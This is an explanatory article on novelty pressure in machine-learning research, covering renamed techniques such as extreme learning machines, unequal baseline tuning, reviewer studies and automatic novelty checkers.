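# Novelty pressure in machine-learning publishing: renamed techniques, weak comparisons and proposed remedies

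## How machine-learning papers earn credit and how gains are measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data, such as labelled photographs or text. Its researchers submit tens of thousands of papers a year. The typical paper presents a new method, names it and reports that it scores higher than earlier methods on a shared test. Reviewers, employers and readers tend to give less credit for testing or improving an old method. This creates *novelty pressure*, an incentive to present work as a new method. Critics say it leads researchers to rename known techniques and to compare their own methods with weak versions of older ones.

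### How the field publishes

Most papers first appear as preprints, which authors post on public servers such as arXiv before peer review. Posting makes the work available immediately and records a date, which matters if someone else publishes the same idea a month later. The 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, one of the field's three largest general conferences along with ICML and ICLR, permits preprints during review partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint".

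Most authors then send their paper to a conference rather than a journal, although journals accept papers all year and NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages. Reviewers, many of whom have papers in the same round, do not see the authors' names. They score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and add an overall score. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Authors may answer the reviews but may not submit a revised paper before the decision, so a reviewer who finds a weak comparison has to recommend either accepting the paper more or less as it stands or rejecting it.

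Originality also affects the overall mark. The handbook's example of a paper that deserves the lowest mark is "a paper with well-known results". An author who discovers that someone has already published the same method under another name has little to gain from saying so prominently. However, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods, and authors may label a submission "negative results", though the handbook warns them to expect a high bar.

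Places at the main machine-learning conferences are scarce. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions (27.4 per cent) for its 2026 conference, based on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at about 60,000. That figure is unofficial, but if it is roughly right, submissions to ICLR tripled in a year.

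Peer review helps institutions allocate "jobs, tenure, grant money, compute", according to the ICLR chairs' explanation of the rules for 2027. A paper's real impact may take years to show, and acceptance serves as a signal in the meantime. The chairs say that reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the finding is "new, unexpected, and important", and they call the second judgement entirely subjective. Competition for acceptance starts before graduate school. In China Science Daily, 侯 (2026) reported on an appeal to university teachers to stop using the number of an applicant's papers in graduate admissions. The article's title, *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, refers to undergraduates who cannot slow down.

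A typical machine-learning paper introduces a method in its title, often with an acronym, and describes it in a few pages of prose and equations. A table follows in which each row is a method and each column is a benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset with a fixed way of scoring. The new method is usually in the last row, and the best score in each column is in bold. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, observed that authors present such results as "wins", and that a win counts as research only if one assumes that the paper's innovation caused the difference and would also help on similar tasks. The table alone does not establish either assumption. Woods added that nearly every call for papers asks for novelty but hardly any defines it, and that researchers mostly take the word to mean a new algorithm or model.

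### Why the first claimant gets the credit

The preference for new work is older than machine learning. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone may use it, and the scientist keeps only the recognition of other scientists for having been first. Merton reviewed many disputes over who was first, including Newton's with Leibniz over the calculus. He noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often argued as fiercely as the rivals themselves. He concluded that vanity could not explain the disputes, and that they came from an institutional norm of science that originality deserves recognition. Later writers call the resulting practice the *priority rule*, under which the first to publish gets the credit and whoever comes second gets little or none.

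The rule gives scientists a reason to work fast, publish what they find and avoid repeating earlier work. It suits theorems particularly well, because one correct proof establishes the result and a second adds less.

When a machine-learning method is first published, nobody knows whether it works beyond the few benchmarks in its paper. Finding out requires rerunning it, trying it on other data and comparing it fairly with older methods, which can easily take more work than coming up with the idea. Testers get little credit for this under the priority rule, which rewards whoever publishes an idea first. The people who named the method get the credit if it holds up, and the tester is left with a refutation but no new method to name if it fails. A doctoral student with one year of funding left therefore has a reason to propose a new method instead of testing an existing one.

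Conferences apply the rule with a short grace period. NeurIPS 2026, which had a 6 May deadline, told reviewers not to reject a paper because of work that had appeared online after 1 March. Two groups who reach the same idea within about two months of each other can therefore both publish. A group that reaches it three years later has no claim to it under the rule, though it may still get credit if reviewers miss the earlier work.

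### Four things that look alike

A reader who finds an old technique under a new name may be looking at any of several situations, and they deserve different verdicts.

*Renaming* means giving a new name to an already published technique, whether or not the authors knew of it. Knowingly claiming such a technique as new is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. It requires evidence that the authors knew of the earlier technique, such as a citation in their previous work or a letter that pointed out the overlap before they published.

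*Rediscovery* means independently arriving at a technique that was already published. It is not disreputable, and it must be common in machine learning, where the ICLR chairs say newcomers may far outnumber experts. It becomes a problem if the authors later learn of the earlier work and continue to take credit for the technique.

A small variation presented as a new method does differ from its predecessor. It may add a term to a formula or combine two known parts. Whether the difference deserves a name depends on its effect, which only an experiment can show.

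Finally, a new name can be justified when a known part takes on a new role. The softmax function, which a classifier uses to turn raw scores into probabilities, has the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for the energies of particles. Temperature and energy levels don't help a programmer who sorts photographs, and the separate name does no harm as long as textbooks mention the Boltzmann distribution.

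The term *repackaging* covers renaming, rediscovery without credit, and presenting small variations or combinations of known parts as new methods. It does not cover cases like softmax.

Whether two methods are the same is a mathematical question, settled by an *equivalence proof*, which shows that both perform the same computation or that one is a special case of the other. Such a proof can be very short. Let *w* stand for the adjustable numbers in a model (its weights), *g* for the gradient of the error, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the size of a training step. Ordinary training replaces *w* by *w* − η*g*. Under "weight decay", the programmer also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, giving (1 − ηλ)*w* − η*g*, where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. Under a "squared penalty", which statisticians know from ridge regression, the programmer instead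 adds (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the error. The gradient then becomes *g* + λ*w*, and the step gives *w* − η(*g* + λ*w*), which expands to the weight-decay formula.

The proof holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used training procedure, rescales each component of the gradient, including the penalty, so the two recipes give different results. In disputes over renaming, the accuser often shows that two methods are equivalent in one setting, and the accused replies that people use the new method in another.

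### What a reported gain contains

Where no equivalence proof is available, the argument moves to the numbers in the table. The older method against which authors compare a new one is the *baseline*, and the reported gain is the difference between the two scores. That difference has several sources:

reported gain = effect of the new idea + effect of unequal tuning and added tricks + chance and selection

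Every method has settings, called hyper-parameters, that the experimenter picks before training starts, such as the step size η, the amount of shrinkage λ and the length of training. Good values differ from task to task, and finding them, which is called tuning, means training the model many times. *Unequal tuning* means putting more of this effort into the new method than into the baseline. It can happen without bad faith, because authors work on their own method for months and adjust it whenever it performs poorly, but may run the baseline only once with default settings or copy its results from an older table. Added tricks can also favor the new method, which may come with more training data, a larger model or a better way of preparing the images than the baseline had.

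Suppose an old method scores 70 on a benchmark with its default settings, and would score 73 if somebody tuned it. A team tunes a new method and gets 74. The table shows 70 and 74, a gain of 4 points. Three of those points come from tuning, which the old method could have had as well. That leaves 1 point at most for the idea, and possibly less, since a longer training run or a lucky one could account for the last point too. (Bad luck could also hide a larger effect, but authors who get an unlucky run usually try again.)

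A researcher who shows that the old method reaches 73 accounts for three of the four points, and everyone who uses that method can benefit immediately. But the researcher has no new method to name. Work that adds to the value of existing methods without proposing another is a *complementary contribution*. It may replicate a result, tune a baseline, refute a claim or show which known improvements combine. If the settings go into a public codebase that other groups build on, they become part of a *shared artefact*, a term that also covers common datasets, benchmarks and tuned baselines.

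Scores depend partly on chance because training uses random numbers to set the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. The experimenter fixes these random numbers by choosing a number called the seed. Training the same method with different seeds gives different scores. The spread of those scores is the *noise floor*, and a gain no larger than this spread is weak evidence that a new method is better.

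Reporting only the best of several variants makes that noise look like progress. If 20 variants of a method are really no better than the original, and their scores follow a bell curve around the same average, each has a 5 per cent chance of scoring more than 1.64 standard deviations above that average. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The best of the 20 has an expected lead over the average of about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.2 for the best of 5 and 2.5 for the best of 100. If the standard deviation between runs is half a point, the best of 20 variants will on average beat a single run of the baseline by 0.9 points, which is nearly all of the gain left for the idea in the example above. If the baseline also gets 20 tries, the expected lead drops to zero.

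Researchers normally pick the best-scoring model on one portion of the data and report its score on another, which removes luck with the particular test questions. This does not remove luck with the random seed, which requires repeating the runs and averaging the results. It also does little to help when a whole field works on the same benchmark for years and publishes the attempts that came out ahead. Woods remarked that researchers guard carefully against overfitting in a single model, meaning a fit to the accidents of one dataset, but have very few safeguards against the same thing across a literature.

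Isolating the effect of an idea requires a *controlled comparison*, an experiment that changes only that idea and holds data, compute, model size and tuning effort fixed. When a paper introduces several changes at once, researchers usually run an ablation study, removing the changes one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The sum above is still a simplification because the parts can interact. Tuning may help one method more than another, and two tricks may work only together. Needing less tuning can also be an advance. If a method scores 74 with its default settings and its rival needs a week of search to reach 73, the first method is useful because it saves that week, and the paper should present the saved time as the advance.

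### Lipton and Steinhardt's diagnosis

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), written for a debate workshop at ICML, is the best-known complaint about these problems from inside the field. It describes four habits that Lipton and Steinhardt believed were spreading: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify where gains came from, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. For instance, "deconvolution", which already meant reversing a convolution, was also used as the name for a different operation.

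Lipton and Steinhardt traced the second habit, failing to identify the source of a gain, to peer review. Reviewers prize technical novelty, so authors emphasize a complicated new model even when the improvement came from formulating the problem more cleverly, preparing the data better or tuning extensively. Many papers proposed several changes without an ablation study to separate their effects, and sometimes a single change had produced the whole gain. Such a paper looks like more work than one with a single idea, even though its authors did too little to test the changes separately. Readers come away thinking that they need all the changes.

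Lipton and Steinhardt's main example was a study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. A series of papers had credited improvements to new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the designs equally, the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. In the sum above, the effect of the new ideas was zero or negative, and the gain came from unequal tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the field might have benefited more from learning the details of the tuning.

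In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt speculated about the causes of bad habits in the field's papers. They suggested that strong results had made people complacent about weak arguments. Because the conferences review in a single round, a reviewer may accept a flawed paper with good numbers, reasoning that rejecting it wouldn't get the flaws fixed by the next cycle either. Rapid growth had reduced the share of experienced reviewers, and inexperienced ones may be more likely to demand a new architecture. Outside the conferences, journalists wanted stories and investors sometimes funded a start-up on the basis of one paper. There is now some evidence on how reviewers behave, but the essay offered little. Its examples cannot show how common the habits were, because the two men chose them by hand, preferring their own papers and those of established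 researchers to spare students.

Lipton and Steinhardt also included the best objection to their standards that they had heard. The 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that set off the deep-learning boom, with a neural network for recognising images, introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the result was so large, and experiments were so expensive at the time, that waiting for cleaner ones was perhaps not worth the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted this, but replied that their standards are often easy to meet, requiring only a few more days of experiments and some extra care in the writing.

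Another objection they reported was that one group of researchers might produce ideas while another sorts and tests them. This division of labour is sensible, and would even excuse a good deal of haste in the first group, but it depends on researchers being willing to join the second, where the priority rule offers the least credit.

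## What reviewers reward and whether they can spot a renamed method

Lipton and Steinhardt based their criticism of reviewers' taste for technical novelty on hand-picked examples. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) used a more systematic sample, the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in total, and marked every property presented as a merit of the work. Pairs of researchers read 40 of the papers and agreed only moderately on which merits a given paper claimed (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much better on which merits were most common overall.

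Performance was the most common, appearing in 96 per cent of papers. Generalization, building on past work, quantitative evidence and efficiency followed, and novelty came sixth with 77 per cent. The novelty was nearly always technical, meaning a new method or theorem. Very few papers claimed merit for using an existing method in a new domain. Introductions often mentioned the limits of earlier work to highlight the paper's own contribution, but according to Birhane and colleagues they rarely criticized another paper's datasets, methods or goals outright. This is the impression of those who read the papers for the study, which gives no percentage for such criticism.

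The 77 per cent figure for novelty depends on how the readers coded the sentences. In an earlier count of papers chosen the same way, from Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the figure was 63 per cent. The figures for the five other leading merits also rose between the two counts, which suggests that the coding had become more generous. Novelty ranked sixth both times.

These papers had all been accepted and then widely cited, so the count describes the way successful authors advertise their work. It can't show that the advertising helped, because rejected papers may claim novelty just as often. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win over reviewers, so papers reveal what authors believe reviewers want. That is reasonable, but those beliefs could be wrong.

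Reviewers' scores give more direct evidence of what they reward. In 2022 and 2023 ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's "technical novelty and significance" and, separately, its empirical novelty and significance. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, using only papers on which reviewers agreed. High-rated papers were accepted and low-rated papers rejected in 93.5 per cent of cases on the technical scale and 97 per cent on the empirical scale.

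However, the form asked about novelty and significance together, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper may mark it down on every criterion. Liu and Zhai conclude that the ratings are inseparable from a paper's overall quality. Choosing only the extremes also makes the link look stronger than it would be among ordinary submissions. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of showing reviewers the same results twice, once as a new method and once as a careful study of an old one.

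### Novelty in other sciences

Research on journals and grants outside machine learning has produced mixed results. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, analysed more than 660,000 articles from 2001, across all disciplines. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair added 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two journals' co-citation patterns to the paper's score, so a pair added little if other papers tended to cite both journals alongside the same third journals, and nearly 1 if they rarely did. One biomedical paper on an epilepsy drug cited 42 journals. Nine of the 861 possible pairs were new, and its score of 6.89 put it in the top 1 per cent of its field.

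After 15 years, such highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent than comparable papers with no new pairs, but also 15 per cent higher odds of being in the least cited tenth. Recognition came late and mostly from other fields. The journals that published them had impact factors (a measure of a journal's recent citations per article) about 17 per cent lower. This suggests a bias against novelty at the better journals, but the data include only published papers, so they can't rule out that researchers sent this work to lesser journals in the first place.

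Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, used journal files on about 27,000 manuscripts, including rejected ones, from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They also looked at pairs of cited journals, but scored how unusual each pair was compared with chance. The most unusual tenth of a paper's pairs determined its novelty and the middle pair its conventionality, so one paper could score high on both. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 per cent. The difference between the most and least conventional fifths was 19.9 points. Mostly conventional papers with a few unusual combinations had the best chance of acceptance.

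Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the pooled journals, outside reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty. Among papers with equally favorable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at the biology journal *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points. The sample omits about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions, because the researchers could score a rejected paper only if it later appeared elsewhere. Journals may also take longer to handle novel papers, according to *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), an Information Matters essay on some 700,000 publications.

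Grant panels seem less welcoming of novelty. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) studied evaluations of medical grant proposals. According to Wang and colleagues, the evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that researchers with a finished paper can use their results to persuade a sceptic, while grant applicants have no results yet.

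These findings don't contradict the complaint about machine learning, because the journal studies measure unusual mixtures of sources, while a NeurIPS reviewer who calls a method "novel" usually means that nobody has proposed it before. A paper that introduces a new training procedure but cites only well-known machine-learning venues would score close to zero on either of the studies' measures. A paper that renames a technique from hydrology and cites one hydrology journal could score very high. Both groups of critics would be right if a field rejected risky combinations of ideas and still rewarded small changes with new names.

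### Experts told to look for the source

Renaming an old method would bring authors little if reviewers could reliably recognize it. The best test so far used research written by language models. In 2024, Si and colleagues asked experts to rate research proposals, and the experts judged those from a language model more novel than those from people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave similar documents to 13 experts but told them to assume that each document copied something and to find out what.

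Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were showpieces from earlier projects, four from Si's study and ten from The AI Scientist, a program that writes complete papers. For the new proposals, the experts named topics they knew well, received five proposals on each and chose three to examine. They scored similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, which amounts to renaming. A 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the supposed source's authors whether they agreed.

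Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24 per cent), seven with a score of 5 and five with a 4. Another six accusations remained unresolved because nobody could reach the authors, and including them raises the share to 36 per cent. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Confirmed cases were more common among the showpieces (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36).

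One of Si's showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answers. Its method matched a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun part by part. The proposal used the name "resonance graph" for what Lin and colleagues had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", the ordinary mathematical term for a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match, which the experts in Si's study had not noticed when they read the proposal.

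Those experts were scoring novelty and feasibility, much as conference reviewers do, and that doesn't require searching for a source. The two groups differed mainly in their task, and perhaps in the time they gave to it, but probably not much in knowledge. About 69 per cent of Gupta and Pruthi's participants were doctoral students or recent graduates, the kind of people you would also expect to find reviewing for a large conference.

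The instruction also encouraged false accusations, as Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge. Their breakdown of scores implies that source authors upheld 12 of the 18 accusations they answered, so a third failed even though these authors had some interest in finding that others had copied their work. A more serious gap is that the experts did not examine human-written papers under the same instruction, and many of those also combine known parts. The 24 per cent figure therefore cannot show that language models repackage more than people do. It also does not carry over to current models, which are far more capable than a model from 2024. It is stronger evidence that readers miss renamed methods, because people asked to judge novelty had missed the confirmed matches.

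Software did no better at finding the sources. Si's procedure already had a language model search an academic database for similar papers and compare the closest ones with each proposal. This check discarded about 1 per cent of proposals, and the documents with a score of 5 had all passed checks of this kind. To test such tools, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given both the disguised proposal and its source, a language model recognized the copy about 89 per cent of the time. When the model had to find the source through the database, the rate fell to 51 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 per cent for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. The test contained only copies, so the rates don't show how often a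 tool would flag an original proposal as a copy.

The difficulty is therefore mostly in finding the earlier paper, since comparing the two texts is fairly easy. Renaming makes the earlier paper hard to find because people and databases search by name, and leaving it out of the references makes it harder still. In medicine, *Recent meta-analyses neglect previous systematic reviews and meta-analyses about the same topic* suggests that authors may omit similar studies, knowingly or not, to create "novelty value" for reviewers. The study did not test this hypothesis.

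### How reviewers argue about novelty

Some reviewers do check whether a claimed contribution is new. For *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen because the reviews discussed novelty at length. The more careful reviewers compared submissions with earlier work themselves instead of trusting the authors' account of it. They pointed out missing references and distinguished a better implementation from a new idea. Some judged each claimed contribution separately, while others gave one verdict on the whole paper, and they expected different amounts of novelty from young and mature fields. One researcher identified these habits by close reading and did not count them. Since the reviews were also selected for discussing novelty, these good practices may not be common.

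Reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. Their conclusions about its novelty matched in 63 per cent of comparisons and their reasoning in 65 per cent. Afzal and colleagues also built an automatic system that retrieves related papers and writes a novelty assessment. It matched the human conclusions 75 per cent of the time and the human reasoning 87 per cent. These rates are higher than those between reviewers, but the comparison favors the system. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, condensed the human reviews into the reference answers and decided whether the two matched. The researchers had also designed the system's instructions after studying the same 182 papers. Agreement with a reviewer also doesn't prove that an assessment is right, since the reviewer and the system can both miss the same earlier paper.

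Two unsigned comments on peer review in natural-language processing (NLP) give different explanations of how renamed ideas get through. In *Comment 195*, a researcher complained that reviewers insist on terms from NLP papers they know, even when the idea came from computer vision or general machine learning and was "simply renamed in NLP for novelty". In *Comment 149*, a senior academic wrote that many reviewers know only the last six months of work and accept papers that largely repeat insights from an earlier generation of models. Neither writer gives an example that a reader could check. The comments are personal accounts of how renaming can survive review, and they don't establish how often it happens.

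### Automatic novelty checks in 2026

Programs that generate research ideas need a way to discard old ones, and conferences short of expert reviewers might want the same tool. In 2026, Liu and Zhai tested ten systems that score novelty, without asking people what was novel. They took published papers on ten research topics and gave each system a pool of earlier work on the same topic. They then added a copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool, which should lower its novelty score. In a harder test, they reworded a quarter of the paper's individual claims and scattered them across different papers in the pool.

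The table shows the percentage of times the score fell for six of the systems. Random scores would fall about half the time. Some systems did worse than chance because an unchanged score counts as a failure.

| System | How it judges novelty | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' metric | Distance in meaning to the nearest paper | 100 | 99 | 66 |
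| Relative neighbourhood density | How crowded the paper's surroundings are | 99 | 97 | 53 |
| AutoResearchClaw check | Overlap of words | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| NovaScore | Claim-by-claim comparison by a language model | 73 | 49 | 43 |
| AI Scientist judge (three topics) | Language model with literature search | 70 | 73 | 50 |
| RAG-Novelty | Language model shown related papers | 28 | 26 | 24 |

The top two metrics use embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They need little computation, and rewording hardly affects their scores. Liu and Zhai had placed the paraphrase in a pool of one or two thousand papers on the same topic, which removes most of the search and helps explain the apparent conflict with Gupta and Pruthi's finding that disguised copies escape detection. Such a pool also leaves out methods renamed from another field,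 since a statistics paper from the 1970s would not be among recent papers on computer vision.

RAG-Novelty came last here, yet it was the only system whose scores closely tracked the ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced its summary of related work with one written for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the scores evidently depended on how good the title and abstract sounded. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. Anyone who validates a novelty checker against reviewers' scores could therefore end up with a program that gives polished writing higher scores. RINoBench, another benchmark from 2026, treats ICLR novelty ratings from the same two years as the correct answers.

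A more elaborate system, OpenNovelty, cites the earlier papers it bases its verdict on. In a trial on 100 papers from two topics, it traced 96 to 100 per cent of paraphrases and 76 to 78 per cent of the scattered claims to their sources, and it wrongly flagged none of the 99 unaltered cases. Liu and Zhai limited the trial to two topics because of the cost.

Liu and Zhai also tested three of the metrics that need less computation on 197 real disputes from ICLR reviews, in which a reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. These cases at least confirm that reviewers sometimes find the source. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the score in only about a quarter of cases, and for NovaScore even those changes were no better than chance. Yin's metric uses only the nearest paper, whereas the named work was typically about the eighth nearest. Liu and Zhai estimate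 that a metric using the nearest 20 or so papers would pick up the named work in more than half of the disputes.

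## Extreme learning machines and the Swish function: two renamed techniques

The extreme learning machine (ELM), a fast way to train small neural networks, got its name in 2004. Swish, a function that large networks use internally, got its name in 2017. In both cases, other researchers had already published the core of the technique under another name. The dispute over ELM has lasted more than a decade, while Google credited the earlier work on Swish in its software documentation within four years.

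### Training with random hidden weights

A neural network with one hidden layer feeds its input *x* to a row of units called neurons and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₁g(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_L g(w_L·x + b_L)

Here *g* is a fixed curve called the activation function, the *w*'s and *b*'s are the hidden weights and biases, and the β's are the output weights. Researchers usually train such a network by backpropagation, which adjusts all of these numbers in many small steps. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, skipped most of that work. Their method, which they had first presented at a conference in 2004, has three steps:

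1. Draw the hidden weights and biases at random and leave them alone.
2. Run every training example through the hidden neurons and write the outputs in a matrix *H*, with one row per example and one column per neuron.
3. Compute the output weights as β = H†T, where *T* holds the correct answers and H† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of *H*.

With the hidden layer fixed, finding the β's is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. The pseudoinverse H† gives the weights with the smallest squared error, and if several sets of weights tie, it gives the one with the smallest norm. When no column of *H* is a linear combination of the others, H† equals (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

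For example, a network with two hidden neurons is trained on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, whose correct answers are 2, 4 and 2. Here *g* is max(0, z), which is easy to compute by hand, and the random draw gives w₁ = −1, b₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b₂ = −1. For the three inputs, neuron 1 then outputs 1, 0 and 0, and neuron 2 outputs 0, 1 and 3. The rows of *H* are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and the rows of H† are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying H† by the answers gives β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The network predicts 2, 1 and 3, and no other output weights would give a smaller squared error with these two hidden neurons.

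Extreme learning machines (ELMs) train quickly. Huang and colleagues trained one in 0.125 seconds on 5,000 noisy points from the curve sin(x)/x. Backpropagation took 21.26 seconds and had a higher error (0.0159 against 0.0097). On a forest-mapping dataset with 100,000 training examples, an ELM took 1.6 minutes, while a support vector machine, a standard classifier, took nearly 12 hours to reach about the same accuracy.

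These gains come from fixing the hidden weights, so any earlier method that also fixed them would have the same gains. The paper credited a 1997 result by Tamura and Tateishi, who had shown that a network with random neurons can fit its training examples exactly. But it cited none of the three predecessors that critics later named, and its experiments did not include the two that most resemble ELM.

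### Three older networks

Broomhead and Lowe (1988) used radial basis functions, neurons that respond to the distance between the input and a fixed centre. According to Wang and Wan's *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”* (2008), Broomhead and Lowe showed that one could fix the centres and find the output weights by pseudoinverse. They mostly considered centres on a regular grid but also introduced the idea of placing them at random. Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin (1992) used ordinary neurons with random weights. Pao and colleagues did the same in the random vector functional link network (RVFL), which they developed in the early 1990s, but added direct links from the inputs to the output.

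The table gives the formulas in one notation. All five networks fix the hidden neurons and fit only what comes after them.

| Network | Output | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Broomhead and Lowe | Σ βᵢφ(s‖x − cᵢ‖) | One width *s* for all neurons, chosen by the user |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Σ βᵢg(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + b₀ | A constant b₀, the output bias |
| RVFL (Pao and colleagues) | Σ βᵢg(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + α·x | Direct links α |
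| ELM | Σ βᵢg(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) | Neither a constant nor direct links |
| ELM, radial version | Σ βᵢφ(sᵢ‖x − cᵢ‖) | A random width for each neuron |

While defending the name in *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, Huang (2015) wrote out how ELMs relate to Schmidt's network and the RVFL. In his equations, Schmidt's matrix is the *H* of an ELM with a column of ones attached, and the RVFL's matrix is *H* with the inputs attached. Setting b₀ or α to zero removes the attachment and leaves an ELM. This amounts to a proof that the ordinary ELM is a special case of both older networks. The converse nearly holds for Schmidt's network, because a column of ones is just one more hidden neuron whose output never changes.

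The extra terms do affect what a network computes. In the example above, Schmidt's constant lets the network match all three answers, with β₁ = −3, β₂ = −1 and b₀ = 5. Pao's direct link does too, with β₁ = 2, β₂ = −6 and α = 10. But the two networks give different predictions between the training points. For an input of 0.5, the ELM predicts 1, Schmidt's network 3.5 and the RVFL 6.

Zhang and Suganthan's *A comprehensive evaluation of random vector functional link networks* compared variants of the RVFL on 121 public datasets. The direct links improved performance in every comparison, while the output bias had mixed effects. ELM leaves out the direct links, which distinguishes it from Pao's network but, on this evidence, makes it perform worse.

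### Huang's defence of the name

Wang and Wan worked in the same engineering school as Huang, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They submitted their letter in October 2006, and the journal printed it with Huang's reply in August 2008. They listed about two decades of theory and applications of networks with random hidden neurons and concluded that "it is not necessary to introduce a new name". Huang replied again, at length, in 2015. His arguments concern the widths of the radial neurons, the theory, and the range of networks that the name covers.

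Huang was right that the formulas treat widths differently. Broomhead and Lowe gave all neurons the same width, while the radial ELM draws one at random for each. Huang added that a single random width would destroy the older network's ability to approximate any function. That objection is weaker than it sounds for the usual Gaussian neurons, because enough Gaussians of one fixed width can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, though a badly chosen width may require an impractical number.

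Huang's main theoretical point was that Lowe's work dealt with interpolation, which means passing through the training points. *Universal approximation* is a stronger property, the ability to approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including between those points. Igelnik and Pao had published a proof of it for the RVFL in 1995, but Huang objected that their proof calculated the hidden biases from the training data. His group's proofs, from 2006 to 2008, allowed completely random neurons with almost any activation function.

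If Huang's account of the older proof is right, this is a real advance in theory, but it came after the method was named. The main theorem of the 2006 ELM paper is itself about interpolation, and the paper's conclusion lists universal approximation among the open questions, with a footnote to a further paper. A more general theorem about an existing method is also a complementary contribution and doesn't make the method new.

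Huang had a better practical argument about autoencoders, which are networks that learn useful features by reproducing their own input. An RVFL can copy the input through its direct links and set its other output weights to zero, in which case it learns nothing. An ELM can't do this because it has no direct links. But anyone who wanted an autoencoder could have removed the direct links from Pao's RVFL.

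The argument from scope is harder to accept. By 2015 Huang used "extreme learning machine" for a whole suite of techniques in which the hidden neurons "need not be tuned", including networks with several layers, wavelets, Fourier series and even biological neurons whose formula nobody knows. He proposed the names "ELM+b" and "ELM+αx" for ELM solutions applied to Schmidt's and Pao's networks, which would label the older designs as additions to the newer one. He also remarked that if small differences didn't justify new names, researchers would have to call almost everything a feedforward network, or go back to the 1950s term "perceptron". He has a point that people need names for variants, but those names should make clear what the original technique was.

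An anonymous group attacked the broader definition in an email of 4 August 2015, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reprinted on his blog as *Pass the popcorn*. They said that three versions of ELM were identical to older methods apart from small omissions or changes. Two were the ordinary and radial networks in the table, and the third was kernel ELM, which they said was the same as kernel ridge regression, published in 1998.

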